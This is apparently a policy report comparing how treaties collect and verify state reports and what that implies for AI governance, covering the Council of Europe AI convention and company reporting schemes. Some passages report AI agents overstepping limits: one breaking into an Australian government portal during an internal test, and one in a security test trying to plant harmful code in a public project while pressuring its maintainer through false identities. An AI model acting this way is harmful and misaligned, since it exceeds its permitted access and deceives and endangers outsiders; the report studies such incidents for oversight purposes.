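If the OPCW finds a breach, its Executive Council can ask the party to correct it. The full conference can suspend the party's rights, and serious cases can go to the UN Security Council. Most of these measures have been tried on Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile that other states helped to destroy. According to a UN official in Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*, the OPCW's staff have been unable since 2014 to confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. The conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the government did not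 correct its declaration. UNODA notes that 19 issues were still open at the end of 2024.

Answers started to come only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) has since found further evidence that the former government withheld information about the extent of its programme. Its teams visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026 and took 15 samples at three of them. A sample from an earlier visit to one of the three had already tested positive for a chemical warfare agent.

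Inspectors could tell quite early that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they lacked free access to places the country had not declared. Yet in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no party requested a challenge inspection, the tool that Scher and colleagues would borrow to find hidden data centres.

### Biological weapons: returns that few people read

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts how negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen it stopped in 2001. The parties do have a system of "confidence-building" returns. By 15 April each year, each government should fill in six forms on the previous year's activities, covering matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories.

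Governments still disagree about whether they have to file returns under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Some regard the returns as voluntary and others as politically binding, meaning that states have promised to file them but have no legal duty to, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* advises that a late return is much better than none.

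Daniel Feakes, who heads the unit, gave the figures at a meeting in August 2025 (United Nations, 2025, transcript). A record 113 parties filed in 2024. In 2025, 67 filed on time and 102 had filed by mid-August, out of 190 parties by SIPRI's count. Thirty-five had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. Most governments let only other parties see their returns.

Other parties seldom read the returns. About 60 people answered a survey at a 2024 workshop for the officials who prepare them. Only 7 percent said they regularly read other countries' returns, while 59 percent said they rarely or never did. No committee reviews the returns either, and Feakes stressed that states had not designed them to assess compliance.

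A return of this kind can prove little. The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 while it ran a huge secret weapons programme. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

Many officials told the unit that they had no legal power to require information from other ministries or laboratories. CBW Events reports that Bhutan's delegate said the main obstacle was resources, not political will. The recent rise in filing gives this some support. The unit has held 55 training events since 2022, and nine countries filed for the first time in 2025. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can tell how many would have filed without the training.

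The unit is tiny. The Biological Weapons Convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five officials and an intern as the meeting's secretariat. The meeting was scheduled for three days, but the parties closed it on the first because they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. A working group has been negotiating improvements to the convention, including on verification, and by August 2026 it had provisionally agreed on about 90 percent of a draft report. The group decides by consensus, and its last planned session is due to begin on 7 December.

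### Ozone: a number and a limit

By 30 September each year, every party to the Montreal Protocol reports how much of each controlled gas it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. The secretariat then calculates the party's consumption, which is roughly production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 50 consumed 70. If its limit was 60, it is 10 tonnes over, and there is no need to debate what the report means.

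Failing to report is itself a breach of the treaty. When a country appears to be in breach, the secretariat first asks it for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions. The committee usually asks the country for a plan with yearly targets, which the full meeting of the parties adopts. The parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the controlled gases.

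Governments sometimes report their own failure to comply with a treaty. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties put conditions on its exports while international funders paid to close factories, and production stopped in 2000. Admitting the problem brought Russia money, and the prospect of such help makes it easier for governments to report honestly.

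Nearly all of the 198 parties now report each year. The secretariat has around 20 staff and a budget of roughly $6 million, which does not cover the full cost of reporting. Part of the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which has $965 million for 2024 to 2026, pays for the offices in developing countries that collect the data.

Even this system missed a large breach for about six years, until measurements of the air revealed it. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. Somebody was making the gas, although parties had reported almost no production for years. In 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the extra emissions, or possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese government moved against illegal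 producers, and emissions soon fell back.

### Whether reporting changes what governments do

A high filing rate does not show that reporting changes anything else states do. Researchers have studied this question most closely for human rights treaties, where they can use yearly scores for abuses such as torture. These scores are based largely on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department.

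Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons, in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015), studied which governments report under the Convention against Torture. Governments were more likely to report if their neighbours did, if they were committed to human rights and if they had capable institutions. Creamer and Simmons also scored the quality of the reports. Democracies, especially new ones, tended to score higher.

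That result makes the effect of reporting hard to measure. Governments that already want to reduce torture are more likely to report on it, so the countries that submit reports would have better records even if nobody read them.

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Creamer and Simmons used their data on reports to the Committee against Torture to estimate how reporting affects conduct. Using regression models, which compare countries while adjusting for measured differences between them, they found that taking part in the reporting process was associated with less torture. Torture was scored on a scale, so the estimates cannot be converted into a number of people spared. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they documented four ways reporting could have such an effect: officials absorb the norms, ministries learn and build capacity, local groups and media use the review to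 press for change, and the committees' work develops the law. This makes the earlier result more plausible, but it is not a second estimate of the effect.

Statistical controls can account for a country's wealth or level of democracy, but not for a justice minister's desire for reform if the data don't record it. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) showed how much such unobserved factors can matter. Simmons had found that states which promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict currency payments mostly kept their word. Von Stein reanalysed the case with a model that allowed for unobserved reasons for making the promise, and little of the promise's apparent effect remained. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year with a different method, which paired similar countries, and still found an effect. The dispute was about accepting a rule, but studies of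 reporting have the same problem.

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) was more pessimistic. Hathaway examined 166 countries over nearly four decades and found that ratifying a treaty was often not associated with better conduct, and was sometimes associated with worse. One explanation was that governments get credit for joining, while weak monitoring lets them avoid changing their conduct. Christopher Fariss's *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) questioned the scores behind such findings. Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter, so the same conduct earned a worse score in 2000 than in 1980. After correcting for this, Fariss found that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better conduct.

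In a 2015 study of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, Jasper Krommendijk found that the committees' recommendations often had little effect, and that governments acted mainly when domestic groups took them up. These are rich democracies with capable ministries, so the result is a reason not to expect much from review alone. The role of domestic groups is also consistent with Creamer and Simmons's account of how review works when it succeeds.

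Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) examines how review affects reluctant governments. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, reviews countries' laws against money laundering and publishes a list of those that fall short. Morse found that listed countries were quicker than unlisted ones to make financing terrorism a crime. Banks treat a listed country as a greater risk, so being listed costs it money.

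Review probably has a modest effect where people in the reviewed country can use its findings, and a larger one where a bad result has serious consequences for the country. An AI treaty might not meet either condition. American journalists and courts could use a critical review of US reporting, but Chinese campaigners would have much less room to use one of China's. If the reports were secret, nobody outside government could use them in either country.

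### Urgent notification

Yearly reports are too slow for emergencies, so some treaties separately require states to warn others. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening. In September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A party must tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected "forthwith" about an accident whose radioactive release could cross a border and be significant for safety in another state. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send updates.

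Other countries rely on the state where a nuclear accident happened to notify them. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The duty to notify covers only serious harm abroad, and the levels that reached other countries were too low to be dangerous. Even if the plant was responsible, Russia might have had no duty to notify them.

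The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties, are more precise. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. It asks whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of the answers are yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours. Each country keeps an office that WHO can reach at any time. WHO may also use unofficial sources, and if it asks a government about a rumour, the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

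WHO had to use that power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. People in Wuhan fell ill during December 2019. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the city health commission's website. WHO asked the government for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, after the deadline for a reply.

Governments also have reasons not to report. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A state that reports an AI incident early might likewise see its companies lose customers.

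A 24-hour rule would also have helped only partly in the Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. Australia learned of the breach by email after 84 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it, and the email came 30 days later. A 24-hour limit starting at discovery could have saved about 29 days. A treaty could shorten the first 54 days only by requiring developers to monitor their agents, which is a much more demanding duty.

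### What makes a report usable

| System | What parties can count | Evidence from outside the report | Help with reporting | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Little | Shadow reports, press | Training | Public criticism |
| Nuclear safety | Some plant data | Questions from other regulators | Training | Criticism from other parties |
| Chemical weapons | Tonnes, sites, transfers | Trade partners' figures, inspections | Training, help with drafting laws | Loss of rights, referral to the Security Council |
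| Biological weapons | Laboratories, outbreaks | None built into the returns | Training, guides | None for a missing return |
| Ozone | Tonnes | Trade partners' figures, air measurements | Funded national offices | Loss of rights, including trade |
| Frontier AI | Chips and computation, but not danger | Patchy | No treaty programme | None |

The ozone and chemical systems produce the most usable reports, but both have most of these features, so we cannot tell from five cases which feature matters most. Standard forms are not enough on their own. Biological weapons returns have used them since 1987, and the forms have barely changed since 1991, although biology has advanced. An AI form would go out of date much faster.

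Some aspects of frontier AI can be counted. A chip transfer has a seller and a buyer, so two parties could declare it separately and a secretariat could compare the figures, as the OPCW does with chemicals. Computation is harder to check. A cloud company can confirm how much a customer rented, but if a developer trains a model in its own data centre, the only records of what it did there are its own. The danger a model poses is not a quantity. A test of whether it can help with a cyberattack gives different results depending on how hard the testers try, so two honest governments could report different findings on the same model.

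Outside evidence is the largest gap for frontier AI. Anyone could sample the air for CFC-11. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of how busy it is, but neither shows what the model inside can do. Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it. Before that, they depend on the company and its government for information, and Australia's experience suggests that even the victim of an incident may not notice it.

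Training for weak administrations matters less for AI than in the other systems, because the United States and China have plenty of experts. Legal power matters more. Many of the officials who prepare biological weapons returns lack it, and an AI regulator would need a statute to obtain it. Help would still be useful to the many states that only use foreign models, mainly with detecting and reporting incidents.

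The parties could write graded consequences into an AI treaty from the start, but it is hard to find a right that a host state would mind losing. Losing its vote did not persuade Syria to comply. Countries that broke the Montreal Protocol's limits had more to lose, because the treaty also controlled their trade and, in many cases, paid for their new equipment.

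## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's convention is the only framework convention on AI and the only direct test of that design in this field. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped to negotiate it, but China did not.

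The treaty is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Many articles in its text (Council of Europe, 2024) oblige each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, equality and privacy. A party can therefore comply by keeping laws it already has. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), non-binding guidance can also count as a measure.

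The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and it covers both programs that score benefit claims and frontier models. No article sets a compute or capability threshold, or a duty specific to general-purpose models. Frontier models are still within the convention's scope. A model that helped someone attack hospitals would threaten the right to life, so a government could cite the convention as a reason to regulate the developer. But a government that regulated only the hospitals' own use of AI might also be complying.

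### Governments, companies and exemptions

Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefits system. For all other private activity, the party can either apply the same principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, the second option does not necessarily require legislation, and voluntary measures are acceptable. In the invented example, Arden could ratify, declare that it would rely on a voluntary code, and leave Northlight with no new legal duty.

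Negotiators made this choice to secure American participation. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), describes the negotiations. The American negotiators would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress was still debating how to regulate companies, and President Biden's executive order on AI largely applied to federal agencies. Britain, Canada and Japan backed the American position. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out, but did not succeed.

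Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in, which is a slight overstatement because a party that does not opt in still has to address private risks somehow and report on how it does so. Companies do not seem to have been worried. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, but company attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, by which time it was clear the treaty would create no direct duties for them.

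Article 3 also contains three exemptions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still be consistent with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

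On national security, it was the United States that wanted the stricter rule. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the convention to cover it partly because governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, since EU governments had insisted on a similar exemption for national security in the EU's own AI Act. Washington therefore got the looser rule on companies, and the EU got the looser rule on security. If Northlight sells the same model to a bank and to Arden's intelligence service, the convention covers the bank's use, but it covers the service's use only for purposes unrelated to national security.

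The research exemption may matter most for frontier AI, because developers often use models internally before they release them. The convention does not define "made available for use", so if Northlight's staff used a model for months before any customer did, Arden could argue that the model was still in development.

In the Medicare case, an agent broke into an Australian government portal during an internal test. A party could reasonably see a threat to privacy in tests of that kind, and the exception for risky testing would then bring them under the convention. But the convention would not clearly have required anyone to warn Australia, because Article 25 obliges parties to exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research, only "as appropriate".

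### Risk assessment and HUDERIA

Article 16 is the convention's closest provision to a safety rule. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider how severe and likely the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and after significant changes. The explanatory report mentions access for independent auditors as one possible form of testing.

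Parties must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, and it does not have to impose a ban after making the assessment.

Article 16 refers to "the context and intended use" of a system, which makes sense for a program that sorts job applications. But a frontier model has no single intended use, and some of its most serious risks come from capabilities its developer never intended. A government could write good rules for frontier developers under the article, but it would have to decide for itself which capabilities to test for and how much risk to accept.

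The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, developed HUDERIA (Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment), a voluntary method to help with such assessments. States that have not signed the convention can also use it.

The method has four parts. Suppose Corvia's welfare ministry wants to use a Northlight model to rank claims for disability benefit. Officials first consider what the system would do, whom it would affect, and whether the risks justify a full assessment. They then consult the people affected, in this case claimants and disability groups. Next they rate each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach, how easily it could be reversed, and how likely it is. Finally they write a plan to reduce the harms, for instance by having a person decide every refusal. They repeat the exercise when the model or its use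 changes.

HUDERIA would help the ministry make this decision, but it would reveal little about whether the same model could write malware. Northlight could also apply the method, but it would have to guess at thousands of settings in which customers might use the model.

Hoxtell reports that the Council of Europe has piloted HUDERIA with members and observers, and that 100 people from 30 countries took part in a training session in June 2025. This shows interest in the method, but it doesn't show whether an assessment has ever changed or stopped an AI system. Hoxtell also warns that HUDERIA is so flexible that states may apply the treaty inconsistently.

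### The conference and the first national report

Article 23 creates a conference of the parties, made up of government representatives rather than independent experts like those on the UN human rights committees. The Council of Europe's secretary general convenes it when necessary, with no fixed schedule. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention, consider additions to it and help settle disputes amicably. Its recommendations are not binding, and no article lets it carry out inspections or impose fines.

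Each party must report to this conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. Under Article 24, the report must describe what the party has done under the two main provisions of Article 3, which require it to apply the convention to public authorities and their contractors, and to address the risks from other private activity. The report does not have to cover anything else. The conference decides on the format, and the convention does not require it to publish the reports.

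If Arden joined, its first report would reveal rather little about Northlight:

| Fact about Northlight | Must Arden's report include it? |
|---|---|
| Rules for public offices that use its models | Yes |
| How Arden addresses risks from its commercial products | Yes, but a voluntary code could be the whole answer |
| Which models it is training, and with how much computation | No |
| Results of its tests for dangerous capabilities | No |
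| Models that only its own staff use | No, and they may be exempt as research |
| Incidents such as break-ins by its agents | No |
| Its work for Arden's army | No, defence is outside the convention |

The other parties would learn Arden's rules. They could ask why a voluntary code was enough, and compare Arden's answer with what stricter parties do. Unlike the parties to the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, they would have no figures to compare.

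National oversight might produce more information. Under Article 26, each party must have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and has the powers, expertise and resources to do so. If Arden gave its body the power to demand documents from developers, it could learn a great deal about Northlight. But the body oversees the convention's duties "as given effect by the Parties", so if Arden had implemented them through a voluntary code, the body would have little to enforce against Northlight. The explanatory report also allows a party to place this oversight inside an existing government body, as long as that body is functionally independent.

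### Ratification so far

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. This is a low threshold compared with the 50 ratifications the climate convention required.

Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. By January 2026 there were 19 signatories, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to the combined lists in Hoxtell's study and Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. Of the five Latin American countries that took part in the negotiations, only Uruguay has signed, in September 2025. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee that wrote the treaty only in 2025, when the text was already final.

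The EU moved first on ratification. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU governments approved it on 21 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

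In September 2026 the EU's ratification was still the only one, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. It cannot be in force in December 2026, because even a fifth ratification in September would have brought it into force only in January 2027. If the fifth arrives during December 2026, the convention will take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports will be due by 1 April 2029. The conference would then have until April 2028 to agree on its rules of procedure.

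The count of one understates support, because the EU signed on behalf of 27 countries. But the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. Unless EU countries also ratify separately, those three will have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. At least 13 of the 19 have signed, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

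Slow ratification is also common. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which likewise required five ratifications, including at least three by member states, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force two years and seven months later. The AI convention would take about as long if it entered into force in April 2027.

Its lack of a main host state is a more serious weakness. Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. China could join only after the convention is in force, and only if every party agreed to invite it. European negotiators accepted a weaker text partly to bring in the United States, but the administration that signed it lost power a few months later.

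This case is some evidence that vague duties are not enough to persuade the states that matter most to join. But a single case cannot show that a stricter treaty would have done better, and Britain and Japan might not have signed one.

### Whether the convention can grow

Defenders of the convention accept that the text is weak and expect it to become stronger with use. Ævarsdóttir (2024) makes this argument in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, while calling the treatment of companies a "significant loophole". The Assembly's legal committee unanimously adopted the report's draft opinion and expected reporting, peer pressure and "a dynamic interpretation" by the conference to bring progress over time.

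Suppose Arden declares that it will rely on a voluntary code. In its first report, Arden has to explain what the code has achieved, and parties with binding rules ask why it has none. The conference might then recommend that "appropriate measures" for the largest developers should include outside testing. Arden's regulator could use the recommendation to argue for a law, and Arden could change its declaration, all without any state having to ratify anything new.

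The cybercrime convention partly supports this argument. It has more than 70 parties, including the United States, which ratified it in 2006. Its committee has issued guidance on how the original articles apply to later threats such as ransomware, and states have added two protocols. But it began with precise duties. Parties must make certain acts crimes and help one another collect evidence, so police forces gain something from every new member, whereas the AI convention offers its parties no comparable benefit.

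The Council of Europe's data protection convention is a less encouraging precedent. It opened for signature in 1981, and states agreed on a thorough update only in 2018. By 2025, too few states had ratified the update for it to enter into force.

Amending the AI convention would be at least as hard, because every party must accept an amendment. The explanatory report envisages protocols for major changes, but the convention has neither a list of protocols to negotiate nor deadlines, both of which Villalobos and Maas recommend to prevent drift. The final text also leaves out several changes that Ævarsdóttir's committee requested before it was adopted, including protection for whistleblowers, investigative powers for national overseers and removal of the blanket exemption for defence.

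Hoxtell's assessment for GPPi falls between the two views. The broad principles should help the treaty last as technology changes, but the treatment of companies and national security will probably limit its effect. A later policy brief, *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (Hoxtell, 2025), points out that the convention has no clearly defined way to monitor compliance and leaves the conference to design one. The first few parties will therefore have unusual influence. They could require detailed public reports, though this might deter other states from joining. Because they must adopt the conference's rules by consensus, any one of them could also hold out for something weaker.

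The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh is more sceptical and calls the convention "expressive hard law". As Portfolio summarises his argument, the convention is binding in form but has so far worked mainly as a signal. Governments that sign it gain a reputation for supporting human rights, and the text is loose enough that they need not change anything at home immediately. Jimoh does not think the convention is only for show, because signatories must already refrain from defeating its purpose.

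Portfolio offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification may require parliamentary votes and legal checks, which take time. Governments may also be wary of the conference because it could gradually create shared expectations about how they should regulate AI. The second explanation would give the defenders some support, because governments would have no reason to avoid a conference they expected to achieve nothing. But the first would be enough to explain a two-year delay, and the ratification record doesn't show which is right.

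The convention could also have an effect through the courts. Hoxtell notes that national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, could use its principles when applying existing human rights law to AI. The European Court's judgments bind the states they are made against, unlike the conference's recommendations. However, its jurisdiction covers only the Council of Europe's members, so it could not hold the United States or China responsible for failing to regulate their developers.

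## Reporting by AI companies today

A government could complete the Council of Europe convention's national report without consulting developers. A report on the models would be harder to write because developers hold nearly all the facts. Several schemes already require or invite AI companies to disclose some of these facts, which gives an idea of what a treaty body could expect to receive.

### Five schemes

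The Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire in which companies describe how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents. It grew out of a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 group of large democracies agreed in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched the questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the answers online.

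The EU's AI Act is binding. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and offer it in the EU, although the EU's AI Office can exempt models or add smaller ones. A code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. Meta declined to sign, so it must show its compliance some other way.

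California's 2025 law SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act copies much of the Californian law but gives companies less time to report incidents. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

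President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of oversight. Technical controls monitor its models during training and use, and should stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the company's board hears from both. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

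The Accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed on some with the White House's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

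| | Hiroshima framework | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force in December 2026?** | Running, but voluntary | Yes; the AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No | Signed, but voluntary |
| **Trigger** | A company chooses to take part | Training above the threshold, release, serious incidents | Release, internal use, critical safety incidents | As in SB 53 | None; controls and audits are continuous |
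| **Deadline for incidents** | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| **Recipient** | OECD | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | New York Department of Financial Services | The company's own board committee |
| **What the public sees** | The answers | Summaries, if needed to deal with the risk | Safety frameworks and release reports, but no incident reports | Safety frameworks and release reports | A timetable for safety controls |
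| **Maximum penalty** | None | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None |

The deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a company cannot wait until it is certain before reporting.

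The reports also differ in depth. New York will require the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU code requires signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it that explains the root cause and the chain of events. New York's form would usefully alert a treaty body to an incident, but the body would need the European report to learn what went wrong.

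### What the schemes have produced

Twenty organisations filed reports in the Hiroshima framework's first round, in spring 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Japanese telecoms and electronics companies, but none of the main Chinese developers. Most of the questions call for descriptive answers, so one company can list the tests it runs while another explains its general approach. A reader cannot rank the two or tell whether either did what it described. The OECD analysed the answers later that year, but it relied on the companies' own accounts.

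Companies have had to report critical safety incidents to California since January 2026, but the public does not know whether any company has done so. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary, the first due on 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no summaries filed so far. Incident reports under the EU code go to the AI Office, which does not have to publish them. Outsiders therefore know less about these binding schemes than about the biological weapons returns, where the treaty's support unit counts the states that have filed.

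The public documents required by California's SB 53 are easier to judge. Each large developer publishes a framework describing how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the first major company to publish one under the law, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives the promises legal force but also gives companies a reason to promise little. Because each company writes its own framework, two companies can comply fully while using different tests and accepting different levels of risk.

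*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, defends this arrangement as a way to generate evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, while public bodies gain some power to check the results. But the study concludes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have copied much of the law, along with any gaps in it.

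Illinois has added a requirement that, from 2028, every large developer hire an independent auditor each year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. METR points out that the audit checks whether a company followed its framework and published the required documents, not whether its models are safe.

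The Accord's auditors have a more ambitious task: they are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work. But they report to the company's board, and without a common method, six auditors could each define "working" differently. For a treaty, a narrow audit that every party can read may be more useful than a thorough one that only the board sees. The best scheme would assess whether controls work, as the Accord does, under Illinois's rules on independence and publication.

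### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well AI agents could solve a cyber security challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unauthorized actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

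AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Evaluators often measure a model's capabilities under these conditions, but customers do not get models in this form. AISI also could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how models behave in ordinary use. It is a good test of the reporting schemes, because it was serious enough for a government to disclose but caused no injury.

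The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing an account, and also contacted others who were affected. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a weaker source, adds that AISI promptly brought in the developers, British cyber security bodies and CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In October AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

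Whether anyone had a duty to report it is a separate question. The deadlines in this table assume that AISI told Anthropic on the day of discovery.

| Scheme | Who would have had to report | Did the rules cover the incident? | Deadline if they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Nobody | No; it asks about procedures | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Anthropic, to the AI Office | Doubtful | 2 August, if it was a cybersecurity breach |
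| SB 53 | Anthropic, to California | Almost certainly not | 12 August |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic, to New York | Not in force, and the definition is close to California's | 31 July |
| White House Accord | Nobody outside the company | Signed two months later | None |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law. The first three are unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), and a loss of control that leads to death or injury. None of these happened with Mythos 5. The fourth requires no injury, but the model has to deceive its own developer to get around safety controls, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive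 a stranger.

An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers' changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Because of that limit, a failed attack on an outsider can fall outside the law, however dangerous it might have been.

The European case is a closer call. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and a regulator might count an attempt to plant harmful code as one. But a breach usually means the attacker got in. It is also unclear how the EU's rules would apply to a special test version of a model running in Britain.

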